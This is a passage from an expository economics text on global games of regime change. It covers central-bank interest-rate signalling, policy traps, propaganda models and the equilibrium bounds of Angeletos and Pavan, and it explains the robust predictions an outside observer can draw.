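With σ = 0.01, the range of intervention shrinks to between 0.30 and about 0.31, because the attack shrinks so quickly above the cutoff that only policy makers very close to it face one worth preventing. The regime threshold stays at 0.30. An observer would almost never see an intervention, so could hardly tell this equilibrium from the passive one by policy alone, although the two have opposite outcomes for nearly every θ between 0.30 and 0.60.

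Which policy makers intervene depends on the payoffs. If the policy maker gains a fixed amount from survival whatever θ is and doesn't mind a failed attack, the weakest types in the critical region intervene. If the noise is unbounded, there are also equilibria in which every policy maker above θ* raises r, because speculators would attack at any lower r regardless of their signals. Angeletos and Pavan later worked out what all the equilibria have in common.

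### Policy traps

*Coordination and Policy Traps* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2003), an earlier version, gives the fullest account of what this means for a central bank. By intervening, the bank reveals that its position is neither hopeless nor secure, and speculators can coordinate on more than one response to that news. Their expectations then determine both whether a measure works and which measure is best for the bank. The paper calls this a policy trap. Suppose speculators will hold back only after a measure that costs 0.5. A bank with θ = 0.4 then gives up defending its currency, although in another equilibrium a measure costing 0.3 would have saved it.

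The paper opens with a *Financial Times* report from February 2001 on the choice facing Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve. Cutting interest rates at once might make him look panicky, but waiting might let the slowdown gather force. When speculators use a sunspot to decide how to respond, the same interest rate sometimes stops an attack and sometimes fails. Angeletos and colleagues connect this with Aart Kraay's finding that raising interest rates has no systematic effect on whether speculative attacks succeed. The finding fits their model, but it would also fit if central banks raise rates mostly when they are already in serious trouble.

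Economists had described "expectation traps", in which a government suffers because it cannot commit to a rule. Inability to commit does not cause the trouble here, and a government may not want to commit to a particular interest rate in advance. This distinguishes the game from one in which a regulator chooses a disclosure rule before knowing what there is to disclose.

Lukyanov (2025), in *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game*, compares policy makers' welfare across equilibria, assuming uniform errors between −σ and σ and a quadratic cost of intervention. Those who intervene do worse in an equilibrium with a higher r*, because they bear a higher cost and the attack ends either way. Stronger policy makers, who do nothing and face a partial attack, can do better. If signals are noisy enough, a higher r* leads many more strong types to stay inactive, so inaction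 looks less like weakness. This requires σ above (1 − r_min)/(2r_min), or 0.75 when r_min = 0.4, which is large relative to the critical region's length of 1. With less noise, nobody gains from a higher r*. In the equilibria Lukyanov analyzes, a rise to r* ends the attack and the harm to those who intervene comes from its cost, although he also describes aggressive intervention as a possible "signal of fear" that invites attack.

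### Why it takes both signalling and a crowd

The model has several equilibria only because the policy conveys information and an attack succeeds only if enough speculators join it. If the policy conveys no information, for example because the policy maker fixes r before learning θ, the usual global-games argument implies a single equilibrium.

To see why coordination matters, suppose the crowd is replaced by one large speculator who can bring down any status quo with θ below 1, and the error ξ lies between −1 and 1. If his signal is below 1 − σ, he knows that an attack will succeed, so he attacks whatever r is. As σ goes to 0, the status quo falls whenever θ is below 1, and the policy maker can't prevent it. Learning that θ is intermediate doesn't deter him, because he can succeed alone. In a crowd, each speculator must also consider how the others will react to the news, and the status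 quo may survive or fall for every θ between 0 and 1 − r_min, however small σ is.

Angeletos and colleagues also distinguish their result from the one for market prices. In Angeletos and Werning's basic model, the price is equally informative in every equilibrium, and the equilibria differ only in how traders act on it. When a policy maker sets r, what speculators can learn from it varies across equilibria because the policy maker's strategy also varies.

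### Are the beliefs arbitrary?

Games in which an informed player moves first often have many equilibria simply because Bayes' rule does not determine what observers should believe after a move that is never made in equilibrium. A modeller can therefore rule out almost any move by assuming that observers would interpret it very unfavourably. The passive equilibrium may seem to depend on a similarly convenient assumption, since it relies on speculators ignoring a rise in r that they never expected to see.

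A standard test for this is the intuitive criterion of In-Koo Cho and David Kreps. Under this criterion, observers cannot attribute an unexpected move to a type that would lose by it even if they responded in the way most favourable to that type. Consider the passive equilibrium with σ = 0.1, and suppose the policy maker unexpectedly takes a measure that costs 0.3. Types below 0.30 would lose even if the attack stopped completely, and types above about 0.68 would lose because the attack they already face is smaller than 0.3. Speculators must therefore believe that θ lies between 0.30 and 0.68, a range that includes values on both sides of the threshold, 0.6. Those with low signals can still believe that the currency will fall, and those with high signals that it will survive, so the attack can continue exactly as before and the equilibrium passes the test. The equilibria with intervention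 pass in a similar way.

Angeletos and colleagues then remove the unexpected moves altogether. They first let each speculator see r with a small private error of limited size. Speculators no longer have public information about r or θ, but they can still tell whether the policy maker chose r_min or r* because the policy jumps from one to the other. If she set r slightly below r* to gain a little, some speculators would notice and start attacking. When the errors are small enough, her loss from the attack would exceed her gain from the lower r.

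In the second variant, each speculator's reading of r has an exponentially distributed error, and with a small probability the reading is unrelated to the actual policy. Any reading can then occur under any policy, so Bayes' rule always determines beliefs and nobody is certain of r or θ. Speculators with very low private signals attack whatever their readings of r, but the others can still coordinate. A speculator who gets a high reading thinks that θ is probably intermediate and that most others have had high readings too. If she expects them not to attack, she doesn't attack either, which makes it worthwhile for the policy maker to intervene at intermediate θ. As the noise in the readings disappears, the thresholds approach θ* and θ**. The proof assumes that C is linear and that the noise in x has a log-concave density, as the normal distribution does.

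Private noise about θ removes equilibria in the basic game because the relation between a signal and θ does not depend on how the players behave. But the information that a reading of r gives about θ depends on the policy maker's behaviour, which depends on how speculators respond to such readings.

### Regimes that distort what people see

Governments can also influence beliefs without taking any visible step. In Edmond (2013), *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change*, a regime spreads propaganda that makes it look stronger than it is, and the game has a single equilibrium. A working paper of the same title, Edmond (2011), sets out the mechanism. The regime knows θ and takes a hidden action a ≥ 0 at a cost, and each citizen sees

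x = θ + a + σξ

Citizens know that the regime has a reason to lie, and they allow for it. But regimes of different strength exaggerate by different amounts, so a citizen who doesn't know θ can't tell how much to subtract.

Suppose distortion costs 1 per unit, attacking costs 0.4, and the noise is normal with σ = 0.1. Propaganda then lowers the threshold from 0.6 to about 0.30. All regimes between 0.30 and about 0.55 inflate their signals to look like a regime at 0.55, so citizens can't use the signals to tell these regimes apart. With σ = 0.01, the threshold falls to about 0.05, and as σ approaches 0, every regime with θ above 0 survives. Precise signals help the regime because they cluster so tightly that a small shift in their average changes many citizens' minds. If citizens could pool their signals and act as one, they could work out θ and ignore the propaganda.

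Propaganda can also hurt the regime. When its cost is strictly convex and signals are very noisy, the threshold is higher than it would be without propaganda, and the regime would be better off if it could credibly commit not to lie. Edmond distinguishes more precise signals from more numerous ones. If additional sources also make manipulation more costly, they make the regime easier to overthrow, unless controlling information has strong economies of scale.

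Edmond attributes the single equilibrium to citizens seeing only the sum of strength and distortion. Angeletos and colleagues' speculators have separate signals of θ and r, so they can agree to treat a high r as a reason to hold back. Edmond's citizens have no separate signal of a on which to base such an agreement. He also examines citizens who receive a second, undistorted signal, which gives them noisy information about a, but his uniqueness proof covers only the single-signal case.

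Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2025), in *Public Communication in Regime Change games*, add an opposition leader who pushes citizens' signals in the opposite direction from the regime, and a group of partisans of unknown size who always attack. Citizens take every signal at face value, which rules out policy traps because people who draw no inferences from propaganda cannot disagree about what it means. According to the abstract, a regime on the brink of collapse refrains from propaganda while the opposition steps up its own. The closed-form solution, for an attack cost of one half, contradicts this, because both sides exert the same positive effort at the brink and their messages cancel out. Edmond's working paper had already considered an opposition facing fully rational citizens. In that version, if the two sides have equal costs, their efforts cancel out wherever the regime survives, and a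 regime with lower costs keeps part of its advantage.

Hiding the defence does not guarantee a single equilibrium, however. In Lukyanov and Yosifov (2026), *Defense Feedback and Global-Game Selection*, a large investor with a noisy private signal can pay to offset part of the attack. He moves at the same time as the traders, who never see his action. If traders attack only on very low signals, his support decides the outcome over a wider range of θ, so he is more willing to give it, which justifies the traders' caution. One example has exactly three equilibria in which traders use a common cutoff. Without the investor's help, the currency would collapse when θ is below about 0.004 in the first, 0.044 in the second and 0.081 in the third, where he never intervenes. Lukyanov and Yosifov proved the count by computer, with rigorous bounds on rounding error, and showed that it survives small changes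 in the parameters. The example needs an attack cost of 0.919, so it shows that hidden defence can produce several equilibria, but not how often it would.

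## What every equilibrium of the policy game has in common

Angeletos and colleagues found their equilibria by guessing strategies for the policy maker and the speculators, then checking that nobody would gain by deviating. This proves that the game has several equilibria, but there might be others that look quite different. In the 2003 version, they had already stated that "robust policy predictions can be made" nevertheless. Angeletos and Pavan later gave an argument that covers every equilibrium. They suppose an arbitrary equilibrium, without showing that it exists, and work out which strategies it cannot contain.

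### The general model

Angeletos and Pavan keep the order of moves but replace the specific payoffs with general functions. The policy maker can then also be a government that needs creditors to roll over its debt, a dictator facing unrest, or a party leader facing defections.

The regime survives if R(θ, r, A) is above 0 and falls otherwise. R increases with θ and decreases as the attack A grows. It may also increase with r, for instance when a central bank borrows reserves. The policy maker receives W(θ, r, A) if the regime survives and L(θ, r) if it falls.

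| Assumption about the policy maker | Reason |
|---|---|
| W and L both fall as r rises | Intervention is costly whether or not the regime survives |
| W does not rise with A | A policy maker who survives prefers a smaller attack, or doesn't care about its size |
| W(θ, r, 0) − L(θ, r_min) rises with θ, for θ above the lower dominance region and r above r_min | Stronger policy makers gain more by stopping an attack that would otherwise succeed |
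| W exceeds L whenever the regime survives | No policy maker would rather have fallen |
| L does not depend on A | A policy maker who expects to fall has no reason to pay for a smaller attack |

An attack costs a speculator Q(r) and, if the regime falls, brings in Z(θ, r). Q may rise with r, because policy can make attacking more expensive. Z may fall as θ or r rises, because a stronger currency loses less when its peg breaks.

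The game also needs dominance regions. Below some θ_low the regime falls even if nobody attacks, so intervention there is pointless. Above some θ_high it survives even if everybody attacks. A speculator who is sure the regime will fall wants to attack at every θ up to θ_high, unless r is so high that no policy maker with that θ would choose it.

A further assumption is that, for any given intervention, policy makers with high enough θ would rather face a unanimous attack than make it. The central-bank example of the previous section lacks this property when the noise is normal, because a unanimous attack lowers the policy maker's payoff by 1 however strong she is, so it also has equilibria in which every policy maker above some threshold intervenes. Angeletos and Pavan find such behaviour implausible, and they show that a tiny change in the game eliminates it. If very strong policy makers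 are occasionally unable to intervene, and speculators can't tell when this happens, a speculator who sees r_min and has a very high signal concludes that the policy maker is very strong but was unable to intervene, and doesn't attack.

The example fits the general model once the harm from a failed attack fades at high θ. Below θ = 1.5, let the payoffs be as before:

R = θ − A, W = θ − A − C(r), L = −C(r), Z = 1, Q = r

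Above that, I assume the harm shrinks towards zero, so nobody stronger than 2 would give up 0.3 to prevent an attack. As before, r_min is 0.4 and the noise is normal with σ = 0.1.

### The threshold without intervention

If no policy maker intervenes in equilibrium, speculators are playing an ordinary global game, which has one threshold, θ#.

To write this threshold in a form that also covers intervention, suppose a speculator sees r_min and believes that the regime falls below θ₁, and that everyone between θ₁ and θ₂ has intervened. Let X(θ₁, θ₂) be the signal that makes this speculator indifferent. When Z = 1, it is the x that solves

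[1 − Ψ((x − θ₁)/σ)] / [1 − Ψ((x − θ₁)/σ) + Ψ((x − θ₂)/σ)] = Q(r_min)

where Ψ is the distribution function of the noise. The left-hand side is the probability that θ is below θ₁, given that it is not between θ₁ and θ₂. If everyone with a lower signal attacks, the attack on a policy maker of strength θ₂ has size

B(θ₁, θ₂) = Ψ((X(θ₁, θ₂) − θ₂)/σ)

Without intervention there is no gap between θ₁ and θ₂, and the threshold solves

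R(θ#, r_min, B(θ#, θ#)) = 0

In the example B(θ, θ) is 1 − r_min at every θ, so θ# is 0.6, the threshold of the basic game.

### Why all who intervene choose the same level

In an equilibrium where at least one policy maker raises r, each policy maker can predict the attack exactly, because she knows θ and the speculators' strategies, and individual errors cancel out in a large crowd. If she expected to fall, she would save money by leaving r at r_min, so any policy maker who raises r must expect to survive.

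Speculators can work this out too, so when they see a level above r_min that some policy maker chooses in equilibrium, they know that the regime will survive, and nobody attacks, however low their signals. Since every such level stops the attack completely, no policy maker will choose one higher than the lowest of them. All who intervene therefore choose the same level, s.

The level still differs across equilibria. Angeletos and Pavan use it to sort the equilibria into a group without intervention and groups that each have a particular s.

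### Who can always save the regime

In an equilibrium with level s, any policy maker can stop the attack by paying for s. The weakest one for whom this is at least as good as falling has strength

θ*_s = the lowest θ ≥ θ_low at which W(θ, s, 0) ≥ L(θ, r_min)

Everyone above θ*_s strictly prefers paying for s to falling, because the gain rises with θ. None of them falls in equilibrium, since anyone who did could do better by switching to s. Some of them can survive the attack without intervening. Nobody below θ*_s intervenes. In the example, θ*_s equals the cost of the measure, as before, so a cost of 0.3 gives θ*_s = 0.30.

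### Reasoning down from the strongest

The argument for an upper limit on intervention starts with the strongest regimes. In the example, no regime with θ above 2 would pay 0.3 to prevent an attack. Suppose a speculator sees r_min and assumes that every regime below 0.30 falls and every regime between 0.30 and 2 has intervened. These are the assumptions most favourable to attacking. They imply that θ is either below 0.30 or above 2, and they make the speculator indifferent at a signal of about 1.15. Attacking is less attractive under any other assumptions consistent with equilibrium, so nobody who sees r_min attacks on a signal above about 1.15.

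A policy maker can now bound the attack she would face if she did nothing. The attack is at most 30 percent at θ = 1.20 and smaller above that, so no policy maker with θ above 1.20 pays 0.3 to prevent it. Speculators who see r_min must then allow for θ between 1.20 and 2. This makes attacking less attractive and lowers their highest possible cutoff to about 0.76, which rules out intervention above 0.81.

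The process stops at the highest strength at which someone would still pay for s when facing the largest attack that remains possible. There are two ways to meet this description. The policy maker may survive the attack but be indifferent between bearing it and paying to stop it:

W(θ, s, 0) = W(θ, r_min, B(θ*_s, θ)), with R(θ, r_min, B(θ*_s, θ)) > 0

Or the attack may be just large enough to bring her down:

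R(θ, r_min, B(θ*_s, θ)) = 0

The bound θ**_s is the highest θ ≥ θ*_s that solves either equation. If neither equation has a solution, no equilibrium with level s exists. In the example, the indifference equation gives about 0.44 and the survival equation about 0.39, so θ**_s is about 0.44. This is the upper end of the range that Angeletos and colleagues constructed directly, but the argument here shows that no stronger type intervenes in any equilibrium with this s.

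### Reasoning up from the weakest

Policy makers above θ*_s survive. Proving that none below it survive takes a second chain of reasoning, which starts from regimes that fall even without an attack.

Suppose a speculator sees r_min and expects nobody else to attack. If no policy maker ever intervened, this speculator would attack on any signal below 0.025, as in the first round of deletion in the basic game. The possibility of intervention only strengthens the case for attacking, because regimes that are going to fall always leave r at r_min, while some that survive may raise it. Seeing r_min can therefore only raise the speculator's estimate of the chance of a fall. So speculators with signals below 0.025 attack, and every regime below 0.14 falls unless it intervenes. None of them does, because a measure that costs 0.3 isn't worth it to them.

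The chain continues as in the basic game, where it rises to θ#. In the policy game, it stops at θ*_s if θ*_s is below θ#, because policy makers above θ*_s can save their regimes. Every regime below the smaller of θ*_s and θ# therefore falls. The table shows both chains for the measure that costs 0.3.

| Round | Nobody intervenes above | Regime certain to fall below |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00 | 0 |
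| 1 | 1.20 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Limit | 0.44 | 0.30 |

In every equilibrium with this s, the regime falls if the fundamental is below 0.30 and survives if it is above 0.30. Only policy makers with fundamentals between 0.30 and 0.44 can intervene.

Both chains need private noise, as in the basic game. But because the meaning of r_min depends on who would have intervened, the argument has to narrow down the policy maker's strategy together with the speculators' beliefs and strategies. The argument also relies on equilibrium from the start, since speculators must correctly understand that s means survival. The bounds may not hold for players who are rational but mistaken about one another's strategies.

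Angeletos and Pavan state the result for equilibria in which nobody randomizes and speculators with the same signal act alike, but the argument holds without either restriction. The policy maker is willing to randomize only at isolated values of θ, and speculators only at isolated signals, so randomizing doesn't change beliefs or the size of the attack.

### Which of these equilibria exist

The five steps give necessary conditions. They don't show that an equilibrium exists for a given s, and they leave a gap when the measure is very expensive. Let r# be the level that a policy maker at θ# would only just be willing to pay for:

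W(θ#, r#, 0) = L(θ#, r_min)

If s is above r#, then θ*_s is above θ#, and the argument doesn't determine what happens to regimes between the two.

Angeletos and Pavan close the gap with a single-crossing condition. Take a policy maker who would survive an attack of size A, and consider her gain from paying to prevent it:

W(θ, s, 0) − W(θ, r_min, A)

The condition is that, as θ rises, this gain can change from positive to negative but not back. If preventing a given attack isn't worth the cost to one policy maker who would survive it, then it isn't worth it to a stronger one either. The condition holds if survivors don't care about the size of the attack, as with a candidate who cares only about winning. In the example, the gain is A − C(s) until the harm from attacks starts to fade, and after that it can only fall.

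Under this condition, an equilibrium exists without intervention, and one with intervention exists for every s above r_min up to and including r#. No equilibrium has an s above r#. The example, where r# costs 0.6, shows why. Suppose a measure costs 0.7. Only policy makers above 0.70 would accept that cost to avoid falling. But they would survive the largest attack they could face by doing nothing, which is 0.6, and they wouldn't accept a cost of 0.7 to avoid a loss of 0.6.

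The bounds θ*_s and θ**_s are also the tightest possible, because for each s there is an equilibrium in which every type between them intervenes. The range is 0.10 to 0.38 for a measure that costs 0.1 and 0.50 to 0.54 for one that costs 0.5, and it shrinks to a single point at a cost of 0.6.

Without a further assumption, there may be equilibria in which only some of the policy makers in this range intervene. In these, speculators who see r_min would have to attack at some signals but not at some lower ones. Angeletos and Pavan rule this out by assuming that the noise has a log-concave density, as the normal distribution does. A higher signal then always makes a fall look less likely, whichever policy makers in the range are expected to intervene, so the attack shrinks as θ rises. Together with single crossing, this implies that every policy maker strictly between the bounds intervenes in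 every equilibrium with level s. Log-concavity alone also guarantees that an equilibrium exists for each s above r_min and up to r#.

Single crossing matters little when the noise is small. Even without it, equilibria with s noticeably above r# disappear as σ goes to 0, and θ**_s approaches θ*_s for any s that stays bounded away from r_min. The same convergence occurred in the central-bank example, where the range for a measure that costs 0.3 is about 1.37σ wide.

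### When intervention no longer proves survival

The weakest step is the inference that the regime will survive if the policy maker intervenes. It requires her to predict the attack exactly. In practice, fundamentals or the mood of less rational traders may change after she acts. Angeletos and Pavan reply that their results still hold if an outside event can bring down the regime whatever r is, provided that the event's probability is low and does not rise with θ. In the example, if such an event has a probability of 0.1 and leaves the policy maker with only the cost of her measure, θ*_s rises from 0.30 to about 0.33. Speculators who see s still don't attack, because a 10 percent chance of success doesn't cover a cost of at least 0.4.

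This reply covers only the easier case, in which intervention still stops the attack completely. If the shock affects the size of the attack itself, the attack might succeed even after a policy maker intervenes. Speculators with low signals might then attack despite s, and the argument that everyone chooses the same level would no longer apply. Angeletos and Pavan expect their results not to be "unduly sensitive" to such shocks, but leave the general case to future work.

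The earlier variant, in which speculators see r with unbounded private errors, partly supports their expectation. Intervention never completely stops the attack in that variant, yet in some equilibria all policy makers of intermediate strength choose the same level. This shows that the pattern can persist, but not that every equilibrium of that variant has it.

The assumption that L does not depend on A is also restrictive, as Angeletos and Pavan acknowledge. They defend it by observing that a deposed dictator may no longer care how large the revolt was, while a central bank that gives up its peg avoids most of the cost of defending it. But a bank may lose reserves before it gives up. Suppose that devaluing after an attack of size A costs the bank A/2. A bank with θ = −0.1 will devalue in any case. If everyone attacks when it does nothing, it loses 0.5, so it would pay 0.3 for a measure that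 stopped the attack. Banks that are certain to devalue would then imitate those that can survive, and speculators could no longer treat the measure as proof that a bank will survive. The argument still works when L depends on A, as long as a policy maker who expects to fall does best by leaving r at r_min.

Countries with weak fundamentals may suffer most when their currency or banking system collapses. In that case the gain from saving the regime could fall as θ rises, contrary to the third assumption in the table. A stronger policy maker might then decline to take a measure that a weaker one finds worthwhile, so even if one policy maker can save herself, stronger ones would not necessarily do so. Angeletos and colleagues analyzed an example of this kind and again found several equilibria, in which the weakest policy makers in the critical region intervene.

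The argument also requires speculators to see the defence and the policy maker to know θ. Neither condition holds in Lukyanov and Yosifov's model, where an investor with a noisy signal of θ defends a currency in secret. Traders therefore can't infer anything from his decision. The investor too acts only in an intermediate range. In one equilibrium, his help would save the currency at any θ between about −0.62 and 0.004, and he gives it when his signal is between −0.49 and −0.13. Because of the noise, he sometimes pays for a defence that fails or that the currency didn't need.

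The general model assumes that the policy maker wants the regime to survive and that speculators profit when it falls. *The Signaling Role of Leaders in Global Games* (2022) instead considers a leader who wants the same outcome as the followers. The followers' game may have several equilibria once the leader has moved, but the game as a whole has only one if the noise is large enough. So signalling to a crowd doesn't always produce several equilibria, and whether it does may also depend on the leader's interests.

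## What an outside observer can predict without knowing which equilibrium is played

An economist who studies past currency crises may eventually learn how strong each central bank was, whether it intervened, and whether its peg survived, but she will probably never learn which equilibrium the bank and the speculators were following. The elimination argument helps because it reduces each equilibrium to one number, the level s to which policy makers raise r if they intervene at all. Angeletos and Pavan use this to derive predictions that hold whichever equilibrium the players follow.

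### A sunspot with an unknown distribution

In the model, a sunspot represents the observer's ignorance of which equilibrium is played. It draws s from a distribution F before each crisis. If s is r_min, the players follow an equilibrium in which nobody intervenes, and the regime threshold is θ#. If s is higher, up to r#, any policy maker who intervenes does so at s, and the threshold is θ*_s. An observer who is sure of the equilibrium puts all of F's weight on one value of s.

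For her, the chance that a regime of strength θ falls is the chance that the draw puts the threshold above θ:

Pr(regime falls | θ) = Pr(threshold > θ)

F cannot depend on θ. Only the policy maker knows θ during the crisis, so speculators can't follow one equilibrium when θ is 0.3 and another when it is 0.5. If the sunspot varied with θ, it would be a public signal of θ, which would change the game. Without this restriction, regimes with θ = 0.5 might always fall because speculators ignore interventions, while regimes with θ = 0.3 always survive because speculators back down after a small intervention.

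Because of this restriction, an observer using data would have to compare countries about which speculators had the same public information. Suppose speculators are more willing to attack some countries, and public statistics show those countries to be stronger. Pooled records could then show strong regimes falling more often than weak ones, even if every crisis fitted the model.

### Predictions that hold for every F

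In the central-bank example, θ*_s equals the cost of the measure, and no equilibrium has a measure that costs more than 0.6. Suppose the threshold's distribution F is uniform between 0 and 0.6. A regime at θ = 0.15 then falls with probability 3/4, the chance that the threshold lies between 0.15 and 0.6. The table also gives the probability that the policy maker takes a measure costing at least 0.1, for two levels of noise. It omits measures that cost less because even quite strong banks would take one that cost almost nothing.

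| Strength θ | Chance that the regime falls | Chance of intervention, σ = 0.1 | Chance of intervention, σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 75% | 8% | 4% |
| 0.30 | 50% | 33% | 2% |
| 0.45 | 25% | 20% | 1% |
| 0.65 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The numbers depend on F, but three features of the table do not.

The chance of a fall never rises with θ, because each equilibrium has a single threshold below which regimes fall, and raising θ can't put it below more of those thresholds. If F instead put half its weight on the equilibrium without intervention and spread the rest evenly, the chances at 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45 would be 87.5, 75 and 62.5 percent.

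Only intermediate types intervene. In the example, only types from 0.1 to 0.6 intervene in any equilibrium with a measure that costs at least 0.1, so no type outside that range ever takes such a measure.

As signals become more precise, intervention also becomes rare because the range of types who intervene narrows, as it did when the measure cost 0.3. The chance of a fall need not change, because θ*_s stays the same.

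This last prediction depends on F staying fixed when σ changes. The model neither implies nor rules out a link between the two. If better information also led speculators to coordinate on a different equilibrium, the chance of a fall would change.

Angeletos and Pavan also predict that when speculators are more aggressive, and keep attacking unless they see costlier measures, more regimes fall and fewer types find it worthwhile to intervene. For example, spreading the threshold between 0.3 and 0.6 raises the chance of a fall at θ = 0.45 from 25 to 50 percent. An observer can't test this prediction directly, because she doesn't see which measures would stop the speculators, but she might use it to estimate F from the outcomes.

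When a model has several equilibria, the theory itself accounts for some of the scatter in the data, because speculators facing similar regimes may have followed different equilibria. In the usual models with one equilibrium, the fundamentals determine the outcome, and the econometrician adds an error term to account for everything the theory misses.

### Bounds that assume nothing about F

An observer can find the highest and lowest probabilities of a fall that any F allows, without guessing F. For regimes with θ between 0 and 0.6, the probability can be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. They all fall if F puts all its weight on the equilibrium without intervention, and nearly all survive if speculators back down after a measure that costs almost nothing. The bounds become informative when the group includes stronger regimes. If θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7, the probability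 of a fall is at most 50 percent, because regimes above 0.6 never fall.

The bounds on intervention are more useful. The lower bound is always zero, since the players may be playing the equilibrium where nobody intervenes. The upper bound depends on the noise, σ. Among types spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.5, at most 65 percent take a measure costing 0.1 or more when σ = 0.1, and at most 6.5 percent when σ = 0.01. As σ goes to 0, the upper bound goes to 0 for any range of types, but not for a single known type such as θ = 0.3, because the threshold could always lie just below 0.3.

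These bounds also deal with the worry about F changing with σ, because they cover every F at each level of noise.

### Common knowledge allows almost anything

If everyone knows θ exactly, nearly all of these predictions disappear. Angeletos and Pavan show that any pattern of survival and collapse in the critical region can then occur in equilibrium. So can almost any pattern of policy, as long as no policy maker chooses a policy that costs her more than survival is worth and those outside the region do nothing. For example, a bank at θ = 0.5 might save its currency with a measure that costs 0.1, while one at θ = 0.8 needs a measure that costs 0.7 and one at θ = 0.9 does nothing and collapses.

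Common knowledge permits this because speculators can treat each θ as a separate game. If the bank at θ = 0.8 tried the less costly measure, speculators would know it was not the bank at θ = 0.5 and could attack anyway. With private noise, speculators stop attacking, whatever their signals, when they see a measure that some policy maker takes in equilibrium, so every other policy maker can prevent an attack by taking the same measure.

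One can measure the difference by plotting every possible combination of a bank's strength, θ, and what it pays to intervene. Under common knowledge, a bank with θ between 0 and 1 may pay any amount up to θ, so the combinations fill a triangle with an area of 0.5. With noise of σ = 0.1, they fill an area of about 0.10, and with σ = 0.01 about 0.01. As the noise vanishes, the area shrinks to zero and only two lines remain, one for banks that do nothing and one for banks that intervene, which pay exactly θ, up to 0.6. When the noise is exactly zero, the combinations fill the whole triangle again.

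When signals are precise, an observer can predict almost exactly what policy makers will do, but very little about whether weak and middling regimes will survive. With private noise, regimes between 0.6 and 1 always survive, and within any one equilibrium a stronger regime never falls if a weaker one survives. But between 0 and 0.6 either outcome remains possible, however small the noise. The undecided part of the critical region in this example has length 1 − r_min, so if attacking cost only 0.1, either outcome would be possible in nine tenths of the region.

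### Who gains from being able to intervene

A policy maker could avoid multiple equilibria by committing, before she learns θ, to leave r at r_min. Speculators would then play the basic game, which has a single threshold of 0.6. Angeletos and Pavan compare her payoffs under this commitment with her payoffs when she can still intervene.

Having the option cannot hurt a policy maker below 0.6, who would fall without it. If she has it, she may survive, sometimes without using it.

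The option to intervene can hurt stronger policy makers if the noise is large. With σ = 0.5 and a measure costing 0.2, policy makers with θ between 0.20 and about 1.18 intervene. One at θ = 1.3 does not, and faces an attack by 14 percent of speculators, compared with 13 percent if nobody could intervene. When speculators see no intervention, they rule out a large group of banks that would have survived, so collapse looks more likely. For any given measure, once signals are precise enough, the attack on strong policy makers is smaller than it would be without the option.

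So the option, like insurance, helps her if she turns out to be weak and sometimes hurts her if she turns out to be strong. She should give it up only if she expects to be strong and speculators are poorly informed. Even then, she can't be sure that keeping it would hurt her, because in some equilibria a tiny increase in r stops the attack on any regime above 0.

However, the comparison covers only a commitment to r_min. Suppose raising r to 0.7 lowers the policy maker's payoff by 0.1. If she commits to that level, the threshold falls to 0.3, and her payoff at θ = 0.5 with σ = 0.1 is about 0.39. With discretion, her payoff is zero if speculators follow the equilibrium in which they ignore interventions. A weak policy maker may therefore want to commit if she can commit to a policy that deters attacks by itself.

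Lukyanov's formulas for comparing equilibria also help compare discretion with commitment. In his version, attacks in the equilibrium with the costliest possible measure are the same as in the game where nobody can intervene. Strong policy makers who gain from costlier measures, as some do when r_min = 0.4 and σ is above 0.75, would therefore do best if they could not intervene. With σ = 1, a policy maker at θ = 1.5 faces an attack of 20 percent if the measure costs 0.3, and 15 percent if intervention is impossible. When σ is below 0.75, no policy maker loses from being able to intervene.

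Lukyanov also suggests that a policy maker may be better off not knowing θ, but this is a conjecture because his model doesn't contain such a policy maker. If she didn't know θ, her choices would reveal nothing about it, but she also couldn't save the measure for when she needs it.

### Whether small changes in beliefs decide the matter

These predictions assume that the game has several equilibria, but a theorem in Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, suggests that this multiplicity may be an artefact of how economists write down their models. The theorem concerns rationalizable actions, which are those left after repeatedly deleting every action that is not a best reply to any belief the player could still hold. The paper describes a player by a list of her beliefs about the state of the world, her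 beliefs about the others' beliefs, and so on. For any such list from a finite model, and any action that is rationalizable for a player who holds it, there is another list, almost identical for as many layers as one likes, under which that action is the only rationalizable one.

A version of Rubinstein's electronic mail game illustrates this. An attack costs 0.6 and succeeds only if both players join in. If the cost is common knowledge, it is an equilibrium for both players to attack and also for both to stay out. Now suppose the cost was equally likely beforehand to be 0.6 or 1.4. Player 1 learns the cost, and if it is 0.6, the players begin exchanging messages and confirmations, each of which has an even chance of getting lost.

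At a cost of 1.4, player 1 stays out. If player 2 receives no message, he thinks the cost is 1.4 with probability 2/3, so he stays out too. If player 1 has sent a message but received no confirmation, she thinks with probability 2/3 that player 2 never got it, so an attack would succeed with probability at most 1/3, which doesn't cover the cost of 0.6. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so neither player attacks, however many messages have arrived.

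If the alternative cost is −0.2 instead of 1.4, player 1 attacks at that cost even if she expects to be alone. The chain of reasoning now leads everybody to attack, because each player puts a probability of at least 2/3 on the other attacking. After a long exchange, players in both versions know that the cost is 0.6, know that the other knows, and so on for many layers. They still attack in one version and not in the other, because the alternative cost differs, even though both players have long since ruled it out.

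Weinstein and Yildiz extend this construction to any game with finitely many players and actions, provided each action is strictly dominant in some state of the world. They conclude that a prediction is robust to small errors about players' beliefs only if it is true of every rationalizable strategy. This condition also applies to the prediction of the basic global game, since its private noise is one of many small changes an economist could make to common knowledge.

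How damaging this is depends on which changes count as small. In both versions of the example, the players' beliefs after many messages are close to common knowledge, but the prior probability that the cost was 0.6 was only one half. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris require the prior probabilities to be close as well. By that standard, a small change can select staying out, which is risk dominant here, but it cannot select attacking. Penta (2013) objects to the assumption that every action is dominant in some state. This assumption amounts to dropping all common knowledge about payoffs, which he considers an unnecessarily demanding test in many settings.

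Angeletos and Pavan reply that it is unclear whether the theorem applies when a policy maker's choices shape the players' information. They suspect that a rich enough set of changes would select a single equilibrium in their game too. But different changes would select different equilibria, and an observer has no data on the high-order beliefs that determine which one. F can then represent the observer's uncertainty about those beliefs instead of a sunspot, and the predictions remain the same.

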